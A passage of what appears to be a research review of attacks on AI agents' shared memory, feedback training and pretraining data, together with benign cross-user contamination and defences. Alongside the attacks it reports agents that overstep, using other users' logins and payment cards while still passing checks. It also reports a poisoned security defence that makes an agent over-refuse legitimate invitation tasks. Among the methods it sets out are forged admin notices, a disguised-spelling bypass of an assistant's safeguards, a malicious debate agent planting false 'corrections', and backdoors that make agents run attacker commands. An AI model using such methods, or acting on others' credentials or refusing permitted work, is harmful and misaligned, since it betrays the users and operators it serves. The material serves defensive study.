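The same office and Slack attacks succeeded at most 3.8% of the time when the researchers put them in documents and other tool results instead of chat messages. The attacker stopped sending messages before the honest users began, but in 57% of the runs where at least one honest task was affected, at least four were. The smallest model was the hardest to poison, but it completed only 12% of the airline tasks without an attack, so it may just have been bad at following instructions.

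The attack messages posed as a notice from an administrator and included forged replies and memory entries, which the agent could not tell from real ones. The results therefore show what happens when an attacker can fake authority in a conversation that the software does not authenticate. They are weaker evidence about how readily an agent would apply one person's plainly worded request to everyone. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

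Patlan and colleagues also attacked two publicly available agents, using accounts they controlled. Continua, an assistant for group chats, had safeguards against instructions that carry over between users. The researchers bypassed them by having the assistant write in a disguised spelling, and it then put the attacker's link in another user's reminder.

ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency, was harder to attack. It refused simple attempts, and the record of these refusals in its history made it more likely to refuse again. But after the researchers planted forged messages in that history through Discord, the agent sent a payment requested on X to the attacker's account, because it used the same memory on both platforms. The paper refers to actual cryptocurrency, but the documented transfers were 0.001 ether each on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market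 value.

As a first defence, Patlan and colleagues used a small language model to sort users into groups by task, and showed the agent only the current group's history. None of the attacks then succeeded. GPT-4.1's task completion rate rose from 72.0% to 75.1% in the office setting, but fell from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting and from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting errors that hid information a user needed. They did not test an attacker who joins the victim's group, who could still succeed, and an attacker with several identities could join several groups. The defence also removes most of the sharing, so it suits a chat in which people pursue unrelated tasks better than a memory meant to pass lessons between them.

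### How outside text gets into memory

An attacker may not need an account. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, criticise AgentPoison and MINJA for assuming access to the memory or the agent, which for a personal assistant would require its owner's credentials. Their attack, GhostWriter, sends the assistant an email with hidden instructions. The agents they tested stored about 98% of these instructions and later acted on about 60%. The criticism is fair for personal assistants, but anyone who shares an agent with colleagues already has the access MINJA needs. With GhostWriter, people outside the team could attack the agent too.

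*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which such text can enter an agent's long-term memory. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in which a web page, email, file or similar source contains the attacker's text. The table shows how often two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, stored that text. It gives two rates for a channel if the researchers tried two types of attack on it.

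| Channel | What makes the agent write | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells it to remember something | 18.3%, 67.9% | 42.7%, 76.0% |
| Standing policy | Text that fits its general instructions about what is worth keeping | 8.3%, 31.7% | 64.5%, 73.3% |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session, when it condenses what it has read | 45.1% | 85.2% |
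| Experience to procedure | A completed task that it turns into a reusable skill | Not supported | 58.3% |

An agent's standing policy of saving useful facts is the hardest channel to guard because the attacker's text need not contain any instruction. For instance, an attacker can present a false statement as company policy, and the agent may save it. In the compaction attack, the attacker repeats a claim in several places so that the agent treats it as important.

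On average, 17% of the entries that OpenClaw stored and 65% of those that HERMES stored affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues explain that HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. GitHub's Copilot resembles HERMES in that it adds recent records to each new prompt, although its agents also check the code that a record cites.

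Dash and colleagues excluded memory shared by several users, as well as attackers who are users themselves. The same channels exist in shared memory, but the rates could be higher because a malicious user can ask the agent directly to remember something instead of hiding the request in a web page.

### Rates in current memory systems

Many newer agents don't store conversations word for word but extract what seems important and rewrite it, which can separate a trigger from its false claim or discard both. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft, an attack on stored experience, all assume that what the attacker submits goes straight into memory. Their own attack survives the rewriting by joining the trigger and the claim in one coherent statement and making the trigger look like a name, since models usually keep names unchanged when they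 paraphrase. It succeeded in up to 95% of attempts. They identify shared assistants in Slack and Discord as one route for the attack, because a message from any member can end up in the memory that serves everyone.

Rewriting protects some memory systems more than others. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They added a malicious instruction once, to a tool result that the agent read during its first task, then gave the agent between 2 and 34 more tasks of the same kind. In the banking tasks, for example, the aim was to make the agent transfer $10 to a particular account. They also tested instructions that a second model had repeatedly revised for each memory system, based on where earlier versions failed.

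| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks affected, basic instruction | Later tasks affected, improved instruction | Affected when the agent retrieved the improved instruction | Later tasks affected after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.4% | 1.5% |
| Letta | A core summary and searchable archives | 15.3% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
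| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 29.3% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Rewriting blocked some of the basic instructions in Mem0, which kept at least part of the instruction in 61% of runs. The other four systems did so in about 98% or more. Graphiti stored nearly every instruction, but its rates are low because its searches return only facts about how things are related, and these facts often left the instruction out.

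The last column supports the finding that legitimate records compete with planted ones. Mixing tasks from four settings accounts for part of the fall in those runs, but every system also had a lower rate than in mixed runs without the earlier conversations. A low rate per task can still affect many runs. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of tasks, but these were spread widely enough that it did so at least once in 45% of runs.

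A planted instruction can also multiply. An agent that acts on a bad record may write a new record describing what it did, which gives the instruction another chance to be retrieved. With A-MEM and the improved instruction, 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included entries that the system had written or altered after the original attack. Multiple entries may also make the instruction look like established practice. A fake rating doesn't multiply this way, because a recommender doesn't create new accounts that submit matching ratings.

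Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues simulated one user whose agent read a poisoned tool result, not several users sharing a memory. Their figures are therefore best evidence for what happens after a bad entry reaches the store, and don't measure how easily another user could put it there.

### Recommenders that are themselves agents

In some experimental recommenders, a language model keeps a written memory for each user and each product and updates it as people make choices. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a seller can corrupt such a system by changing only the product's description, which sellers normally write themselves. The attack, called DrunkAgent, needs no fake accounts.

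The altered description has two parts. One is promotional text that the researchers improved by trial and error on a stand-in recommender, much as AIA does with fake profiles. The other contains instructions that stop the product's memory from changing, so the promotional text stays there whatever customers do afterwards. DrunkAgent tries to prevent the correction that happens in an ordinary recommender, where honest ratings gradually dilute a false one.

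For each test user, the recommender ranked the target and nine other products. On a dataset of CDs, the target came first for 5% of users before the attack and 40% after it. Six other ways of altering the description, including using ChatGPT to make it more appealing, put the target first for at most 8.1% of users. The attack also raised the share from 3% to 24% for office products and from 4% to 23% for musical instruments. All of these recommenders used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

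### One rating and one record

A planted record has rough counterparts to most parts of an attack profile.

| Attack profile | Purpose | Counterpart in a memory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target item | Receives the dishonest rating | The false claim or harmful action |
| Selected items | Reach a particular audience | The patient, product or topic that the victim will ask about |
| Filler items | Make the account resemble real users | An ordinary question or statement that resembles future requests |
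| Unrated items | Play no part in the attack | Topics on which the agent is unlikely to retrieve the record |
| Attack size | Gives the fake accounts enough weight | Enough planted records to win one of the few places in the prompt |

MINJA is closest to the segment attack, in which Eve's fake accounts rated the favourites of fantasy readers. Both aim at a narrow group and leave everybody else's results mostly unchanged. But Eve had to imitate her audience's tastes, while Mallory has to imitate the questions the doctor will ask. In a hospital, knowing a patient's identifier and a few routine questions may be enough for that.

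The largest difference is in the effect of a single contribution. Suppose a recommender predicts a rating from 20 neighbours with equal weights, and an attacker replaces one neighbour who gave the item a 3 with a fake account that gives it a 5. If both accounts have the same average rating, the prediction changes by

$$\frac{5-3}{20}=0.1$$

To move the prediction by a full point, the attacker would have to replace ten of the 20 neighbours in this way.

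Suppose an agent retrieves three records before it looks up a patient. Two good records point to patient A, and one bad record points to patient B. The agent cannot combine the two patients' files, so it has to choose one. If it follows the bad record, the whole answer is wrong, and any prescription based on it could be wrong too. The good records limit the damage only if they lead the agent to ignore the bad one.

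The agent often does ignore it. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents that retrieved the basic instruction acted on it in 14% to 24% of tasks, depending on the memory system. Even the improved version exceeded 50% only with Letta. MINJA's high rates are weaker evidence about single records than they seem, because the attacker plants many records and the agent may retrieve several at once. The contrast is therefore between a small, nearly certain change and a complete failure that happens some of the time.

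The usual measure of an attack on a recommender is the percentage of fake accounts. This measure is of little use for a shared memory, because one account can plant all the records an attack needs. The total number of honest records also matters less than how many of them answer the victim's next question better than the planted record does.

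## Poisoning what agents learn from many users, 2025 to 2026

Some agents store conclusions as well as records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agents do this. After each task, a language model writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently next time. It then merges lessons that call for the same behaviour into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson each.

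*SkillClaw* (2026) applies the same idea across many users. Each user's agent uploads its sessions to a central engine, which uses them to rewrite a shared set of skills and sends the skills back to every agent. One user's session can therefore change what all the agents do, even if none of them retrieves it.

### False successes

An agent that learns from past successes can be misled by false ones. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker gives the agent a file that looks like project documentation but contains code. When the agent runs it, the code builds a store of past experiences and saves it where later sessions, including other users' sessions, will load it. In the test, the store held 100 sound experiences and 10 dangerous ones labelled "validated" and "safe". One dangerous experience recommended skipping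 the checks on a data file and marking them as passed, and another sent personal data to an outside server for cleaning.

Srivastava and He then tried 12 ordinary requests. The agent retrieved 48 experiences, and 23 of them (47.9%) were dangerous, about five times their share of the store. The agent used results from two searches, one by shared words and one by similar meaning, so a planted experience had to match a request in only one of these ways.

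The experiment measured only retrieval, not how often the agent followed the bad advice. The attacker's file also supplied the 100 sound experiences, so the planted ones were never tested alongside a real team's history. The attack works only on agents that run code they find in documentation.

### An insider who helps the team

A stricter system could store only the work that led to a correct result. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) shows how an attacker can get around this rule. In its experiments, three AI agents answer multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and taking a majority vote. If the answer is right, the system stores the whole debate. Before each new question, it shows the agents the three most similar stored debates.

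One of the three agents is malicious. It knows a future question and wants the team to give a particular wrong answer to it. It chooses up to three related questions that come earlier and helps the team answer them correctly, but adds a note to its own reply. In the note, it describes the future question and gives the wrong answer as a "correction" that applies only to cases of that kind. Because of this restriction, the team still answers the current question correctly, and the system stores the debate as a success.

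The table shows the percentage of questions where the attack changed the team's answer from the correct one to the attacker's choice. All the agents used GPT-5.4-nano.

| Attack | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker argues in the final debate, with no planted note | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| Planted note, attacker absent from the final debate | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
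| Planted note, attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Planted note, attacker present, and an auditor misses both | 15.7 | 45.8 | 67.2 |

Agents found the same claim much more persuasive as part of the team's history than as one member's opinion. In one medical question, they had to choose which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. Another agent refuted the wrong answer when the attacker gave it directly, but when the claim came from a stored record of a success, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer and still chose the wrong one.

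The attack was weaker, changing 22% to 40% of the answers, when the team used G-Memory, which organises past debates and selects from them. It was weaker mainly because the poisoned debates reached the agents less often.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a large, established store. Each test began with an empty store and only ten earlier questions, so three poisoned debates could fill all three retrieval places. Few attackers would know the coming questions. The insider was also an AI agent rather than a human user, although a user whose remarks enter a shared record would have a similar opportunity.

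### Misleading lessons from true experiences

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker needs to plant anything false. In most of its 1,016 cases, an agent reads a history of experiences, forms a policy from it and decides what to do in a new situation. Each case has a clean and a poisoned version that differ in one respect.

Pan and colleagues counted only decisions that a model made properly both without memory and with the clean version of it. The table shows how often the poisoned version led to the attacker's choice in multiple-choice tests of six models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in every row and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest.

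| What the attacker changes | How the poisoned version differs | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The attacker writes the stored lesson directly | 20.4% | 90.6% |
| Evidence | Invented experiences replace some of the real ones | 19.1% | 78.5% |
| Scope | The experiences are real, but the history makes them seem to apply more widely than they do | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Selection | The memory keeps a different subset of the same real experiences | 52.4% | 84.3% |
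| Order | The agent processes the same real experiences in a different order | 37.1% | 95.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was fairly resistant to false content and invented evidence, but true experiences misled it about half the time when their scope or selection was misleading. A filter for false statements would find none in the last three rows.

In further tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an agent subjected to scope poisoning decided properly in 99.4% of situations where the lesson applied, but in only 26.7% of those where it did not. An operator who tested the lesson only in its original setting would miss this failure. Selection poisoning worked by leaving out the experiences that would have corrected the lesson. When the agent learned from the full set of experiences, its rate of proper decisions rose from 28.8% to 96.2%.

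The researchers chose the subsets and the order, which an outside attacker may be unable to do. The rates therefore measure how much damage such control would allow, not how easily someone could get it. A user of a shared memory might still achieve something similar by contributing many true experiences from one unusual setting.

### A defence that learned to refuse

An over-broad lesson can also stop people from working. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that reviews an agent's actions and writes a security rule after each harmful episode. They hid an instruction in outside content that an agent read while working in a simulated Slack workspace. The instruction told the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote could restrict adding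 people in general, when the problem was that the request came from untrusted text.

Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate tasks that involved inviting or adding people. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18, or 36%. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. Its success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts. An operator who counted only blocked attacks would conclude that the defence was working perfectly. After further harmless use, success on the affected tasks recovered to only about 60% to 65%, and the rule stayed in memory.

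This resembles a nuke attack on a recommender, except that it suppresses a type of work instead of a product and needs only one contribution. Noor and Jiang tested one agent at a time, but a team that shared its security rules would also share the refusals.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not obey it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. More direct attempts to corrupt SED also failed. For example, forged audit logs and receipts did not fool its judge in any of ten tries.

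Noor and Jiang tried two ways to keep the rules narrow. The first shows a similar but legitimate action to the model that writes the rule. The second tests each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests and rewrites it if it would block them. In the second batch, the first method raised success from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first raised it from 44% to 72%, and the second to 60%, so neither method was consistently better. The agent still refused some requests even when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

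### Votes that change the model for everyone

Operators can also train the model itself on users' upvotes and downvotes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how one user could exploit this to teach a model a falsehood. The attacker can only ask questions and vote on the replies, not write the training examples. So they ask the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvote the false one whenever it appears. The attack is stronger if the prompt also includes the question that other people are likely to ask.

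The researchers simulated these votes and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. On two-option questions, the share of answers that endorsed the claim rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial headlines, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. Even 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time.

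The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers were false.

Insecure code was the exception, because with only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote turned off the check that confirms a server's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. The attack may therefore be more dangerous for coding agents than for general knowledge. Commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

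A recommender normally keeps one rating per account for each item, so 100 false ratings of a book require 100 accounts. If a feedback system counts every vote, one person with a single account can vote for the same falsehood 100 times. Limiting each account's contributions on a subject would force the attacker to create fake accounts (Sybils), as in a recommender.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

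In a recommender, honest data dilutes dishonest data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for language models. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text.

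Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

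The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. By contrast, the number of fake accounts in a 1% attack on a recommender grows in proportion to the number of users.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller training stage that adapts a model to a purpose. Using a hundred times as many clean examples had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. This result is more relevant to shared agents because users supply fine-tuning data when an operator trains on their sessions.

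Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it never contains the trigger, and so gives no examples of what should follow it. An honest rating of Eve's book, by contrast, directly counteracts a fake one. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their votes, that most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and cannot cancel the false claim. As with planted records, the amount of honest data about the attacker's target seems to matter more than the total amount.

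The number 250 applies only to this simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to make an agent secretly call a tool. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and it worked often only with about 1,000 or more. This also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They used a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command after seeing a rare string. The backdoor survived, but it was far weaker when there was less poison. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20%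 of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it did so on 1.4%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the text.

Getting documents into the training data is also harder than writing them, because developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to post comments on between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents through. The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

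### Removing a bad contribution after merging

Once the bookshop identifies Eve's two fake accounts, it can undo their effect. Deleting them brings Maya's predicted rating back down from 3.27 to 1.80. If the shop uses matrix factorisation, it has to retrain on the remaining ratings, but the fake accounts will have no effect on the resulting model. Both repairs are possible because the shop still has every rating and knows which account gave it.

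Merging lessons from different users can take this option away. Suppose five colleagues' sessions teach an agent to run the tests before each release, and an attacker's session adds an exception for changes to the settings. A language model merges all six lessons into one guideline that includes the exception, and the system discards the originals. The operator then has no separate record to trace to the attacker or delete. A list of contributors would help only partly, since removing the attacker's name would leave the exception in the guideline.

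IBM's system reduces this risk by merging two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other. But Jayaram and colleagues found that an earlier version had silently dropped the support counts and other information about where guidelines came from. A high count shows only that many tasks produced the same lesson, so it can't replace knowing the sources. For example, one well-supported guideline was to keep fetching pages of results until a page came back less than full. The agent assumed that a full page had 20 items when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page.

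Deleting an original record often doesn't remove its contents from an agent's memory, even when the operator can find the record. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent a secret code, let the system write a summary of its memory, and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. When the system tracked which messages each summary came from and rebuilt the affected summaries, the researchers never recovered the code. The summaries in these tests copied the messages word for word and the tracking was complete, so the repair would be harder in a system that paraphrases.

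Ordinary memory software creates many such copies. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 conversational turns. But merging can preserve the link to the source. *Stashbird* (2026) records which conversations support each stored relationship between people or things. When a user deletes a conversation, the system removes any relationship that no other conversation supports and rewrites the summaries that depended on it.

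An operator could also keep every session and repeat the merging without the attacker's sessions, which would be the closest equivalent to retraining a recommender. Traces of the attack may still remain, because agents that followed the bad lesson will have produced new sessions that seem to confirm it. The rebuilt memory may also differ in unrelated ways, since the *MemForm* results show that the same experiences can produce different lessons when the agent processes them in a different order.

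A model trained on votes is easier to repair in one respect. If the operator has logged each vote with its account and kept the earlier version of the model, it can remove the attacker's votes and train again. But it first has to discover the attack and identify the votes that caused it, which it can't do by looking up a list in the model's weights. Poisoned pretraining documents are harder to remove, because the operator may not know who wrote them and would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

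## Contamination without an attacker, 2026

In the hospital example from the first section, user B tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent later applies that definition to user C, who means the calendar year. B correctly gets a count of 2. C also gets 2 instead of 0, the answer the agent correctly gave when user A asked the same question before B did. Nobody lied, and C has no reason to suspect that another user's definition affected the answer.

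The example comes from *No Attacker Needed* (April 2026), in which Yang and colleagues tested how readily agents make this kind of mistake. Unlike the attacks in the previous two sections, benign contamination can happen without anyone trying to mislead the agent, when two users want different things.

### What the agent carries over

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by what the agent wrongly carries over from one user to another. The types can overlap.

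| Type | What carries over | What the first user wanted | What a later user got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | Microbiology cultures counted as lab tests | A list of the most frequent lab tests that included cultures |
| Transformation | A way of processing or presenting results | The number of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" | "Nonzero" instead of 1 |
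| Procedural | A way of doing the work | Messages with links left out of a count, because most are automated | A ranking by total messages that left some out |

Each request was reasonable in the context where the first user made it. For example, a dashboard may need to show only whether a patient has visited. The harm came from keeping the instruction without the conditions under which it applied.

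### The same task with and without the earlier request

To show that shared memory caused a mistake, Yang and colleagues ran each later task under two conditions. Let $S$ be the memory before the first user's interaction and $S^{+}$ the memory after it. In the notation of the first section, a later user $v$ with request $x_v$ gets one of two answers:

$$y^{-}=f(u_v,x_v,R(S,u_v,x_v))\qquad y^{+}=f(u_v,x_v,R(S^{+},u_v,x_v))$$

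The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the earlier interaction changes the output. The researchers kept only later tasks that the agent completed correctly without that interaction, so a changed output normally meant a new mistake.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, 25 for EHRAgent and nine for the Slack agent from MURMUR. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times. On the two hospital databases, the contamination rate was 59.6% for MIMIC-III and 70.7% for eICU. On Slack, it was 57.4%.

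These rates do not show how often a real team would have the problem. Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that were closely related to the conventions. EHRAgent's memory held only five records and the agent retrieved four, so even random retrieval would have returned the misleading one 80% of the time. In a larger store, other records might crowd it out, as they did with planted records. Some conventions were odd, such as an instruction to double the total hospital cost for a billing summary. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer one might ask what an ambiguous term means.

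The results do show that an agent will often apply a related record to the wrong person once it has retrieved it, even when no attacker has worked to make the record persuasive. MINJA's deliberate attacks on the same agent succeeded about as often as this benign contamination on MIMIC-III and more often on eICU. The two studies used different tasks and memory stores, so the rates are not directly comparable, but benign contamination was clearly not minor by comparison.

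### Cleaning records before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a write-time sanitiser, which uses a language model to clean each interaction before the agent stores it. The model keeps the underlying task and removes personal definitions, formatting rules and working habits. For instance, it should reduce "count last year's patients (past 12 months)" to "count last year's patients". If it cannot safely separate the task from the personal details, the agent stores nothing.

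The table shows the contamination rate without and with the sanitiser.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The sanitiser worked well on Slack because the conventions there existed only as words in a conversation, which it could remove. EHRAgent's records also contain the code that answered the earlier question, and the conventions survived in that code.

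In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration between the first and last readings, ignoring its direction. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser deleted the instruction to ignore direction but kept the code. When another user asked for the change with its sign, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. The code was wrong for the first user too, since the range of all readings is not the size of the change from first to last, so this case combines contamination with a programming error.

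A rounding convention may be a single function call, and a definition of "recent" may be a single condition, so a tool that edits code could in principle find and remove either. But a procedural convention can affect the whole program, including which tables it combines and in what order, leaving no single line to delete. This may explain why procedural contamination fell least on both databases.

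Task difficulty may also explain why the sanitiser nearly eliminated transformation errors on eICU but not on MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries combine at least three. Yang and colleagues think the agent copies old code more often when writing new code is hard. They suggest storing a cleaned description of each task and having the agent write new code every time. The agent would then lose much of the help that a worked example gives with difficult queries.

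A sanitiser can also remove too much. If everyone at the hospital reports on the past 12 months, B's definition is what C needs. A model that sees only B's conversation cannot determine whether the definition is B's habit or the hospital's policy.

### Mistakes that look like answers

Without the sanitiser, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98% of its failures on eICU and no answer in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, it gave no answer in 41% of failures. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the databases' structure. Altered code often stops working on MIMIC-III's complicated tables, but it usually still runs on eICU and returns a plausible number.

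C would notice a crash, but has no warning that a plausible number is wrong, and so cannot report the mistake. This also weakens any defence that relies on feedback from the recipient. For example, Resnick and Sami's influence limiter could detect that B's advice is bad for C only if C found out that the count was wrong.

### Using another person's login

An agent can also act in the wrong person's name. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They put 763 past logins from all the users into one memory. With their main settings, the five notes the agent retrieved included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed.

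The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. So and colleagues therefore separate the probability of harm into three parts:

$$\Pr[\text{harm}]=\Pr[\text{exposed}]\times\Pr[\text{used}\mid\text{exposed}]\times\Pr[\text{account changed}\mid\text{used}]$$

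Measuring only exposure amounts to assuming that the last two probabilities are 1, which overstates the danger. Yang and colleagues designed their study so that the probability of exposure was close to 1, so their rates mainly reflect what happens after retrieval.

In a stress test, So and colleagues similarly replaced the user's own login for one app with somebody else's and presented it as a credential from the user's previous sessions. Seven models each used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, used it in 31 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of them, so the probability of harm was 15/35, or 43%. That figure doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the wording practically invited the agent to log in.

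When the researchers added the user's own login to the store next to the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and to none for Sonnet. An agent is therefore more likely to act in somebody else's account when it works for a newcomer whose own details are not yet in the store. New films in a recommender are similarly vulnerable because they have few genuine ratings to counter false ones.

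Naming the owner prevented most of the misuse. The researchers compared notes that began "Earlier session" with otherwise identical notes that began "Earlier session for" and a name. Across all the models, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. Adding the name also helped when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not simply matching a name to a similar username.

Other ways of giving the same information were less reliable. A tag at the end of the line reduced misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials reduced Sonnet's misuse to 25 runs. When the notes wrongly listed the requester as the owner, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet did so in 19. The software should therefore take the name from the authenticated session rather than from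 a model's guess. However, agents with only correct logins in memory completed three to five fewer tasks per model when they had the owner-labelled notes.

Ordinary success measures missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, it bought the right earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

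### Other people's preferences

An owner's name helps with logins because each login is for one person's account. It helps less with a definition or preference, because knowing who stated it doesn't show who else shares it.

The audit of ShareMem from the first section measured how often agents applied other people's preferences despite labels and instructions. Hu and colleagues gave agents up to ten preferences at a time and reserved at least seven places for the current user's preferences when enough were available. They examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. A failure counted as interference only if the agent had used a specific value from another user, the current user's preferences did not support that value, and the value broke the requirement the agent failed. A language model screened the failures, and three repeat judgments had to agree.

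By this standard, interference explained 235 of 6,809 failures in service tasks (3.45%) and 166 of 4,904 in coding tasks (3.38%). The rate in coding tasks ranged from 0.33% for DeepSeek to 10.69% for Gemma. In one service task, the user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but another user had ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered it hot and attributed the choice to the current user. Another agent booked business class for someone who required economy, because a different user preferred business.

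The true rates could be higher, because Hu and colleagues did not measure how many cases their screening missed. They also did not test a version without labels, so the audit cannot show how much the labels helped. When they removed the reserved places and ranked all preferences by similarity to the task, on average fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user, and performance fell.

Separating users' memories would not prevent every such mistake. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that apply one user's valid preference to other people or to a shared decision. In one example, a user likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears, which may not suit everyone else involved.

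### Why a detector of malice cannot help

User B's record has none of the features that fake-profile detectors look for. B is a real employee with one account, the definition is correct for B's work, and no group of accounts is promoting it. A filter for hidden instructions would find nothing either.

A more accurate detector would not solve the problem. Let $v(m,u,x)$ be 1 if record $m$ helps user $u$ with request $x$, and 0 if it misleads them. For B's record and the question about last year's patients,

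$$v(m,B,x)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(m,C,x)=0$$

A detector that examines only the record gives the same verdict, $d(m)$, for both users, so it has to be wrong for one of them. C gets a wrong count if the operator keeps the record for everyone, and B has to explain the definition again if the operator deletes it. The operator needs a test that also depends on who is asking and why.

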